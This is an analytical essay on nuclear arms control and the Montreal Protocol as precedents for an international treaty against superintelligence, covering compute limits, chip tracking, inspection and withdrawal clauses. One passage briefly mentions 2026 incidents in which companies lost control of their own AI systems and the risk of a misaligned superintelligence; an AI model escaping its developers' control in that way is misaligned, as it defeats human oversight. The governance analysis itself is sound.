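The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill in May 1944, and Franklin Roosevelt in August, of a post-war arms race. In September the two leaders rejected the idea of revealing the bomb project in order to agree on controls. Their successors took up much the same idea. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

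The American government now needed a plan to present. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that included Bush, Conant and Groves. It gave the detailed work to five consultants, including Oppenheimer, led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, rejected the obvious scheme, in which states promise not to build bombs and inspectors check. Countries would still have mined uranium and run reactors, and inspectors would have had to guess each country's intentions. Acheson's committee agreed that an agency with only police-like functions offered "little hope".

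*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and leave safer research to countries and companies. Breaches would be easy to recognise because no country could lawfully mine uranium on its own, so an inspector who found a national mine would not need to establish its purpose.

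Under the plan, the United States would share its knowledge in stages, ending with how to build a bomb. Other governments needed the first disclosures to judge the plan, and Acheson's committee estimated that these might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946 and told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power should be able to veto them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out controls afterwards. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The talks had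 effectively failed by the end of the year, although negotiations continued until the Soviet bomb test of 1949, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 post about lessons for superintelligence.

### Why the plan got a hearing, and why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this period for lessons about AI. They conclude that a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world affairs can make governments consider proposals that would normally seem naive. Both conditions existed in 1946. Even hard-headed believers in national power supported international control, though some did so cynically. By the middle of that year, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of achieving it.

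Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure to bring atomic energy under international control "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. The American and Soviet governments expected very different things from an agreement, had conflicting interests around the world, and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. A better-drafted plan would probably have failed too. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, which is at best part of the explanation. Zaidi and Dafoe relied mostly on histories of the American side because less has been written about the Soviet side, so their account of American motives is better supported than their account of Soviet ones.

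The AI proposals list many ways in which AI would be harder to control than atomic energy, but some differences would make it easier. The great powers of 1946 had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than the United States and China do today. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so no country would have to give up a weapon that only it had. The United States would still have to give up a technological lead, and Chinese officials would have to admit foreign inspectors.

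### Knowledge that is secret from birth

While the UN talks continued, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave a civilian commission control of fissionable material. It also restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on making the material or using it for power, but the commission could release information it judged harmless.

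Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. A scientist working alone, with no government contract, can commit a crime by disclosing their own discovery. The courts have never settled whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before it could reach the Supreme Court. The act was also hard to reconcile with the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme, under which the United States would gradually have told other countries what it knew.

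### What the agency and the treaty can do

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy while keeping them separate from weapons. The IAEA's inspectors visit civil power plants and research reactors to ensure that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material to military use, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains. They monitor more than 700 declared facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

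The United States and the Soviet Union began serious negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1965 because both feared that the bomb would spread. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. By that year, China had tested a bomb and Israel had probably built some. The treaty now has about 190 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

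| Institution | What it could inspect or control | What it could forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (proposed in 1946) | All useful uranium and thorium, and the plants that process them | Any dangerous atomic work outside the Authority |
| US Atomic Energy Commission (1946) | Fissionable material and atomic secrets within the United States | Disclosure of restricted data |
| IAEA (1957) | Civil nuclear sites, mainly in countries without nuclear weapons | Nothing by itself; it reports breaches to the UN |
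| NPT (1968) | Relies on IAEA inspectors | Members without nuclear weapons may not acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers may not pass them on |

AI proposals most often cite the IAEA as a model, but the NPT lets the United States and China, the countries an AI agency would most need to inspect, keep their nuclear weapons. Two missile treaties are a closer precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed them in 1987 and 1991, more than 40 years after the Baruch Plan, and under them each side's inspectors visited the other's military sites.

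### An early AI version

In September 2023, Miotti proposed a Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*. It would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and it would share its breakthroughs only after proving them safe. Everyone else would be subject to a global limit on the computing power used to create an AI system. Miotti compares this limit to the way countries already handle uranium.

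Miotti names the IAEA and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as models for MAGIC. Neither fits very well, because the IAEA accounts for uranium but sets no worldwide limit on it, and CERN has never had a monopoly on particle physics. MAGIC most resembles the Atomic Development Authority, which governments considered but never created. That doesn't make MAGIC a bad idea, but the nuclear institutions that Miotti credits with helping humanity survive were much weaker than the one he proposed.

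### The 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It sets out 15 articles and gives precedents for almost all of them, many from nuclear treaties. The paper cites these precedents to show "that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective".

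In the proposal, AI chips take the place of fissile material. Within 120 days, anyone with a cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a facility declared to an international technical body. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and would count even a broken chip as working until they had certified its destruction.

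The draft also limits training runs, by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve; only listed methods allowed | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles | More than two years |

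The times are based on an assumed speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ low-precision operations per second, which is half the theoretical speed of 16 chips. The ban would begin at about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Developers could keep models they had already trained, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

Because a chip's location does not show what it is being used for, the draft allows for cameras, measurements of power use and inspectors who rerun a company's declared work to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips. With current methods, this would let a company run a finished model but make it hard to train a new one.

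Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train in a week a model that now requires a banned amount of computation. They would therefore prohibit research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, distributed training and more efficient AI chips. They cite the born-secret rule as a precedent, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside some organisations.

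This is probably the weakest part of the draft. By 1946 the American government had hired most of the people who knew its atomic secrets. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend leading AI conferences. They acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

The draft also reverses Baruch's position on the veto. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus, even to order a surprise inspection, so either government could block an inspection of its own sites. This makes the agreement easier for both to sign, but each would have to rely on its own spies and satellites when it most suspects the other.

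As a last resort, members could respond to a violation with cyberattacks, chip seizures or military strikes, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter those attacks, but China does, and an American strike on a Chinese data centre could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent.

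### Objections to the nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers in June 2025, describe the nuclear control system as essentially an export cartel. It works because buyers have few other ways to get enriched uranium and plutonium if suppliers withhold them. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have already taken many advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make comparable ones. Trained models can also be copied, and companies have commercial reasons to distribute them widely. Horowitz and Kahn would rather adapt bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

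Restricting AI would also interfere with its many ordinary uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas businesses, hospitals and armies can all use AI. This is a strong argument against regulating all AI like plutonium. It is weaker against the 2025 draft, which would leave existing models in use and focus on preventing superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give whoever built it a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

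Scher and colleagues largely accept the point about copying. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. The draft includes no plan to recall these models. That may be acceptable while the models are fairly harmless, but with each year of delay, the models beyond control would be more capable.

Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspection than to a state-run project. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But AI companies hold the knowledge a regulator would need, and they have much more to lose from a ban than power companies do from a safety inspection.

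The absence of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima may matter less than critics suppose. Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, which supports this view. A disaster might put AI controls on the agenda, as the bomb did for atomic energy controls in 1946, without producing an agreement.

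Smaller alarms have already had some effect. On 28 July 2026, after months of cybersecurity scares and incidents in which companies lost control of their own systems, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. This request falls far short of accepting a ban, but it goes further than asking for voluntary standards.

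### Can inspectors track the chips?

The best reply to Horowitz and Kahn is that few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. Two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain, but think inspectors could still monitor production. Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under a special arrangement, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying it.

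Chips already in use are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By the draft's arithmetic, 100 hidden chips could finish a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in about four months. The largest runs likely in 2026, at around 4 × 10²⁷ operations, would take 10,000 hidden chips almost 13 years.

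Tracking AI chips could therefore prevent a country from secretly matching today's largest training runs, even if a modest number of chips were smuggled, but it could not prevent every small violation. It would also become less useful as researchers learned to get the same capabilities from fewer chips, so verification through chips depends heavily on the ban on such research.

In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja argue that a slowdown need not wait for tamper-proof devices that monitor chips without revealing trade secrets, as some supporters of a slowdown believe. Under their proposal, the United States and China would place inspectors in each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read messages, computer logs and code but not to change anything. Most AI companies already record much of this information for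 their own purposes. The inspectors could enforce narrower rules than a limit on total computation, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on AI research without supervision.

Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors did not learn how to build a better warhead, but someone who reads an AI company's code may learn how to build a better model. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal such secrets fairly easily. They may be right, but a government that suspects theft is still likely to resist giving inspectors official access. Their scheme would suit an agreement to slow down better than a permanent ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of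 a year.

### What happens when a country leaves

The NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, changed its mind, and left in 2003. Many countries do not recognise the withdrawal. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, but North Korea has kept its weapons. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles.

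Scher and colleagues would let countries leave, but a country would gain almost nothing by doing so. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack it. These terms might deter a small country, but if the United States or China left, the others could enforce them only by confronting a nuclear power.

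*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months, so members would need to be free to respond in that time. The two proposals guard against different dangers. A long notice period gives members time to stop one of their own from breaking away, but it could restrict them while an outsider overtakes them.

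Finke would also end the agreement after five years unless its members had agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or voted for a two-year extension. Scher and colleagues set no time limit and expect the halt may have to last for decades. Finke's proposal assumes a limit on training computation but no ban on research. If training efficiency kept tripling each year, a training run at the limit after five years would achieve as much as one using 243 (3⁵) times the computation at the start. Progress would probably slow, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, but AI could still become much more capable before the agreement expired.

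Members would also need to know when they could safely lift the limits. None of the treaties Finke surveyed includes a condition for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for expert consensus that methods of aligning superintelligence work, and for a track record of solving alignment problems over several years. Finke objects that governments may disagree with the experts about how much risk is acceptable, and that companies would have a strong incentive to meet the letter of any condition without making AI safe. Finke would therefore have a new international organisation propose the conditions after the limits had taken effect, a method adapted from the ozone treaties.

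## The Montreal Protocol and proposals for an AI treaty

Finke borrows from the agreements that protect the ozone layer, the most important of which is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It limited a product that companies already sold instead of developing a technology, and governments carried it out with ordinary environmental and trade law, not emergency powers. Some campaigners for a treaty against superintelligence cite it because every country has joined and it drove a profitable technology almost entirely off the market.

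### From a chemistry paper to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) became popular as refrigerants because the alternatives could catch fire or poison people. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, plastics and, most of all, spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper arguing that CFCs would rise slowly into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine would destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light, and because the reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, it could go on to destroy more. Researchers had estimated in 1971 that losing 1 percent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

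The United States, which accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, was among the first to act. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) gives the public much of the credit, since American consumers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Spray cans were easy to give up, and people could readily picture the threat of skin cancer. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. The next year the agency used an existing law on toxic substances to ban CFCs in most aerosols, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95 percent.

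The industry resisted further limits. A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". According to the blog post *Lessons from Ozone*, the company said in 1975 that it would stop making CFCs only if scientists worldwide agreed on the danger and regulators acted. Most European governments thought the evidence too weak to justify the expense. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports and listened closely to its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. In 1982 even some of President Reagan's negotiators said the United States would not have banned CFC aerosols if it had known in 1977 what it knew by then. From 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy the ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing.

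In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on later rules but did not require them to cut CFC use. The same year, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent between 1957 and 1984. This "ozone hole" changed the politics of the negotiations. In 1986 a large scientific assessment concluded that continued growth in CFC use would destroy much more ozone.

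DuPont supported an international freeze on CFC emissions in 1986. Sunstein finds its reasons unclear, but the company had made progress on substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and it could expect an advantage over foreign companies in selling the substitutes. DuPont warned that an agreement needed as many members as possible, because otherwise production would move to countries outside it. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

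Two dozen countries and the European Economic Community signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987. In 1988 a NASA panel confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole, and DuPont decided to stop making them. The original treaty had only required members to halve their use of CFCs, but in London in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely and to pay poorer countries' costs.

### What the treaty required

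The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (printed by HMSO, 1990) covered five CFCs and three halons, a related group of chemicals. Each country had to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998. It also had to freeze its use of halons from 1992. Officials weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys and applied the limits to each group's total, so a country could start with whichever uses were cheapest to give up.

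The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 20 and exported 50 would have consumed 70. Officials could calculate consumption from factory and customs records without inspecting refrigerators.

Members could tighten the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could change the limits, as long as the countries in favour accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. The decision bound every member, including those that had voted against it, and took effect six months after they were notified. Adding new chemicals was harder because it required an amendment, and amendments bind only the countries that ratify them, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

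Members needed up-to-date evidence to make these decisions. The treaty required them to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. A year before each review, they had to convene panels of experts on the science, environmental effects, technology and economics. According to Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), the experts set out options but did not recommend policies, and they did not represent governments or companies. Some experts on the technology panel came from industry because the latest work on substitutes had not yet appeared in journals.

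The trade rules put pressure on countries outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year. They then had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too. They also had to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them. A non-member could escape the import bans by proving that it obeyed the treaty's limits. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, called this use of trade restrictions novel.

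A developing country could delay each cut by ten years as long as it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. The 1987 text promised such countries help with new technology but provided no money. In London, the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones' extra costs of complying. Seven countries from each group sit on its executive committee, and a decision needs a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone. The fund helped persuade China to join. India had worried that it would depend on rich countries for the substitutes.

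The original Montreal Protocol had no general exemption for essential uses. Members later allowed exceptions where society needed a chemical and had no good alternative. If a country misses its targets, a ten-member committee first offers it help or extra time and publicly names it.

### Why governments joined

Within the Reagan administration, the EPA favoured strict controls and the White House budget office opposed them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers largely settled the argument. It found that the benefits of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the costs of the controls, using either the EPA's or the industry's estimate of those costs. Both the Council and the EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165, an average of about 28,000 a year.

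The result depended partly on how much weight economists gave to people who were not yet born. Economists usually value a future benefit less than a present one, and a higher discount rate gives distant lives less weight. Sunstein notes that the administration used a relatively low rate, though the future people it counted were Americans.

Sunstein concludes that the United States would have gained from making the cuts even if no other country had. It therefore did not face the prisoner's dilemma often used to describe arms races. By contrast, influential studies using the same kind of calculation found that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on climate change, would cost Americans more than it gained them, and the United States refused to join it.

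Almost every other country also joined the ozone treaty, which American self-interest does not explain. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty has to get countries to join, make them comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Many treaties do only one or two of these. Canada, for example, ratified Kyoto, but its emissions in 2005 were 30 percent above its target. Barrett attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade restrictions.

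An example with invented numbers shows how trade restrictions can work. Suppose ten identical countries are each deciding whether to join a treaty to give up CFCs. A country that joins loses 5 points by giving them up and gains 2 points from the protection its own cuts give its people. It also benefits from other countries' cuts, but it does so whether or not it joins, so that benefit doesn't affect its choice. Without trade restrictions, each country is 3 points better off outside the treaty.

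Now suppose that members stop trading in CFC products with non-members, and that each country loses 1 point for every trading partner it loses. If *k* of the other nine countries have joined, joining is worth 2 − 5 − (9 − *k*), or *k* − 12, and staying out is worth −*k*. Joining is better when *k* is more than 6.

| Other countries already in | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Better choice |
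|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0 | Stay out |
| 3 | −9 | −3 | Stay out |
| 6 | −6 | −6 | No difference |
| 7 | −5 | −7 | Join |
| 9 | −3 | −9 | Join |

When membership is low, the trade restrictions discourage countries from joining, because a new member gives up trade with everyone outside. Once five other countries have joined, an outsider loses more from the restrictions than a member does, and once seven have joined, the difference exceeds the 3 points a country saves by staying out. *Earth stewardship*, which draws on Barrett's work, describes this as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which a country prefers to do its part as long as most others do theirs.

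The treaty also had ways to get countries past the tipping point. It could come into force only once it had been ratified by at least 11 states or regional organisations that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption, so early members did not risk making the cuts almost alone. The Multilateral Fund made joining cheaper. In the example, if a fund covered the whole 5-point cost, a country would want to join once four others had.

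A threat to restrict trade works only if other countries believe it. Trade restrictions usually also hurt the countries that impose them, so those countries have a reason to back down. Barrett argues that members of the Montreal Protocol had a reason to go through with the threat, because the restrictions would stop CFC production from moving to non-members and undoing the members' own cuts. He writes that members never had to impose the restrictions. Experts decided that a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing any was impractical, and members never adopted it.

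Barrett thinks treaty design explains only part of the Montreal Protocol's success. Ozone loss also harmed every country, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements. But he adds that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

### Results, and two problems

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99 percent of the chemicals it controls, according to the International Science Council's *Happy birthday to the Montreal Protocol* (2022), and all 142 developing countries had stopped using CFCs and halons by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its pre-1980 state around the middle of the century. Computer models suggest that by 2030 the treaty will be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year. By November 2023 countries had paid $5 billion into the Multilateral Fund.

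The treaty has also slowed global warming, because CFCs trap heat. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 it had cut greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which were among the replacements for CFCs, don't damage the ozone layer, but some of them warm the planet thousands of times more than the same amount of carbon dioxide. In 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce the use of HFCs. Rich countries agreed to start by 2019, most developing countries by 2024 or 2028, and a few of the hottest by 2032. At the time, scientists estimated that carrying out the amendment fully would avoid up to 0.4°C of warming by 2100.

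The second problem was cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the treaty had banned worldwide since 2010, were rising. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced them to illegal production and use in China. The Chinese government acted against some of the offenders, and by 2020 emissions had largely fallen back. The treaty had no inspectors to find the factories first, but CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, so scientists could detect production without knowing where it was.

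### The precedent in two AI proposals

The popular version of Miotti's plan for a world monopoly on advanced AI cites nuclear institutions. The longer paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), also cites the Montreal Protocol. Member countries would require cloud computing companies to block any training run above a set size, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations. The consortium itself would first try to build models that match existing ones and are provably safe, and would build more capable models only if it succeeded.

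Some of the plan resembles the Montreal Protocol. Members would refuse to sell AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules, much as the protocol restricted trade with non-members. They would also share the consortium's discoveries, beginning with fields such as medicine, to give other countries a reason to join. Hausenloy and colleagues present countries' joint move from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology" as a precedent for their institution.

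But the Protocol is a precedent only for the ban. Its members did not restrict research on refrigeration to one laboratory. Companies competed to find substitutes and worked out many of the details with local regulators, and the political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor think this experimentation was the main reason the treaty worked. Under MAGIC, one institution would do the most important research. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that this could slow progress on safety. They also say they have not considered whether such a ban is politically feasible, the question that the ozone case could help most to answer.

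The HFC example also supports a warning elsewhere in the paper. If a consortium learned to get the same abilities from smaller, safer models, others could apply its technique to the largest models and make those much more powerful. HFCs solved the problem chemists were working on but worsened another, and research on safe AI could do the same.

Aaron Scher makes a more modest claim for the Montreal Protocol. His August 2025 seminar talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), covered an early version of the agreement that he and his colleagues published later that year. In it, he lists the Protocol alongside treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He tells his audience not to conclude that an AI treaty would be normal or easy. He uses the examples to show people who think regulating AI development is "totally crazy" that governments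 have done similar things before.

Scher uses the Montreal Protocol to argue that an AI treaty is possible, and up to a point the argument succeeds. Governments, including those of the main producing countries, agreed to end a whole class of products and then did so. Scher gives several reasons why AI would be harder, including that companies expect far more from AI than anyone expected from CFCs, and that people do not yet generally see AI as dangerous, as they do nerve gas. He also gives one reason why it might be easier, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill the people who built it along with everyone else.

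### Substitutes and the companies that sell them

Consumers could accept substitutes for CFCs because they wanted cold food and hairspray, and did not much care which chemical provided them. The ban proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would similarly leave alternatives available, since it would not cover specialised AI systems such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection. A hospital that wants more accurate scans would lose little, but a company that hopes to automate most of its office work would lose a great deal, because it wants to buy general ability.

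Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that most CFC substitutes were not ready in 1987 either. *Lessons from Ozone* stresses that DuPont had spent years calling alternatives technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after the treaty. Sunstein's account suggests that DuPont already had good reason for confidence in 1986. Both accounts are probably right, because a chemist can have a promising compound years before a factory can make it cheaply. The 1987 treaty also required countries to cut CFC use by only half, over more than a decade, so they could begin with spray cans and leave the difficult cases for later. A ban on superintelligence has no similarly easy place to start, unless governments count the abilities that today's models already have.

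Companies' interests matter here as much as the technology. In a 2026 blog post on why the ozone treaty is hard to copy, Jehn observes that CFCs were one of many chemicals their manufacturers made, whereas an oil company without fossil fuels has almost nothing left. If governments stopped the development of more powerful AI models, Google and Microsoft would still have their other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on AI and would be closer to the oil company's position.

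Even an AI company that could survive a ban would lack DuPont's main incentive, which was that it could expect to outsell its rivals in the new chemicals. If governments capped how capable models could be, the leading companies would have to stop at the cap while their competitors caught up, and prices would probably fall. The July 2026 statement on pacing AI development, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, is therefore more like DuPont's 1986 support for a freeze than its decision two years later to leave the CFC business. Companies may support a slowdown that preserves their relative positions and still oppose a permanent halt.

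### Counting chemicals and counting chips

By one count, only 15 companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals when the problem emerged. Even fewer companies make AI chips. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that this narrow supply chain would let governments monitor and enforce a ban. Scher tentatively estimates that about three factories worldwide make the main AI processors. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Baxter proposes a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol that would regulate computing power instead of CFC production.

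This is a strong reply to the claim that AI is too widespread to control. Its weakness is that counting chips would not measure harm as directly as counting CFCs did. CFCs themselves caused the damage, so a tonne less meant less damage wherever it would have been used. Chips do no harm by existing, so Scher and colleagues combine chip tracking with checks on what the chips are doing.

A fixed limit on computation would also weaken over time, unlike a limit on CFCs. A kilogram of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone now as it did in 1987, but the same amount of computation trains a more capable model each year. Miotti warns that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence may be too small to monitor.

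### The size of the market

Scher roughly estimates that AI is one and a half orders of magnitude, or about 30 times, bigger than the CFC market was when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. He says the CFC market was worth around $10 billion then, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion when he spoke. The second figure is 400 times the first, but the two aren't directly comparable because one is the size of a market and the other is the value investors put on a company's whole future.

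Comparing annual spending gives a similar result. Five American companies invested $342 billion in AI and data centres in 2025, 34 times Scher's figure for CFCs. Adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap, as would counting the refrigerators and air conditioners that depended on the chemicals, but AI is still a much larger industry and is growing quickly.

A ban can still be worth its cost when the market is larger. American officials weighed the cost of CFC controls against more than five million deaths, and the deaths that people like Scher fear from AI would outweigh almost any cost. But the costs of a ban would fall immediately on particular companies and investors, and those companies can spend far more on lobbying than DuPont could.

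It would also be hard to compensate them. The Multilateral Fund collected $5 billion over more than 30 years, which is about what those five investors spent every five days in 2025. The fund paid poor countries to adopt a cheap alternative, whereas most of the losers from an AI treaty would be shareholders in rich countries. Voters would be unlikely to support paying these shareholders to give up profits they had hoped to make.

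### Acting before the proof was complete

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol without waiting for the final scientific results. In the International Science Council's account, the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon says researchers were still flying aircraft over Antarctica to measure the chemicals involved as governments signed. This complicates the argument, made by critics of an AI treaty, that governments acted on ozone because scientists had measured the damage.

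When governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, chemists had already described in 1974 how CFCs destroy ozone, instruments had recorded a 40 percent loss of ozone over Antarctica, and doctors could estimate roughly how much skin cancer would follow. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for superintelligence. People who study the risk disagree about how superintelligence would cause harm as well as how likely that is.

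The American aerosol ban of 1978 is a better precedent for acting on theory, because it came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Governments then agreed to stricter limits as the evidence improved. They agreed to halve CFC use after the hole was found, and to end it after scientists had confirmed the cause. At each stage, the cost they accepted was roughly in line with what they knew. That history supports early, low-cost restrictions on AI, such as registering large clusters of chips. It gives less support to a complete ban now, before anything like the ozone hole has appeared.

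They can answer that an ozone treaty could safely start small, because members could tighten the first cuts if they proved too weak, and the damage would come slowly and eventually heal. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog without knowing how far away the edge is. If that is right, evidence of the danger could come too late to use. The ozone case cannot settle this, because nobody involved faced a danger that might arrive all at once.

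### Military value and a single defector

Many officials expect AI to determine who wins a war, which no government expected of CFCs and halons, although armed forces used both. Trade restrictions are a weak threat against a country that thinks its survival is at stake. In the example above, suppose a country loses 20 points rather than 5 by giving up advanced AI. Even if all nine others are members, joining is then worth −18 and staying out is worth −9, so the restrictions would have to be more than twice as severe to change the decision.

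Such restrictions would also be harder to make credible. The United States already limits sales of advanced chips to China, and China is building its own supply. As that supply grows, the threat of withholding chips would weaken. Restrictions on goods made with AI would face the same problem that defeated the ban on goods made with CFCs, because a customs officer cannot tell from a shirt or a car whether AI helped to design it.

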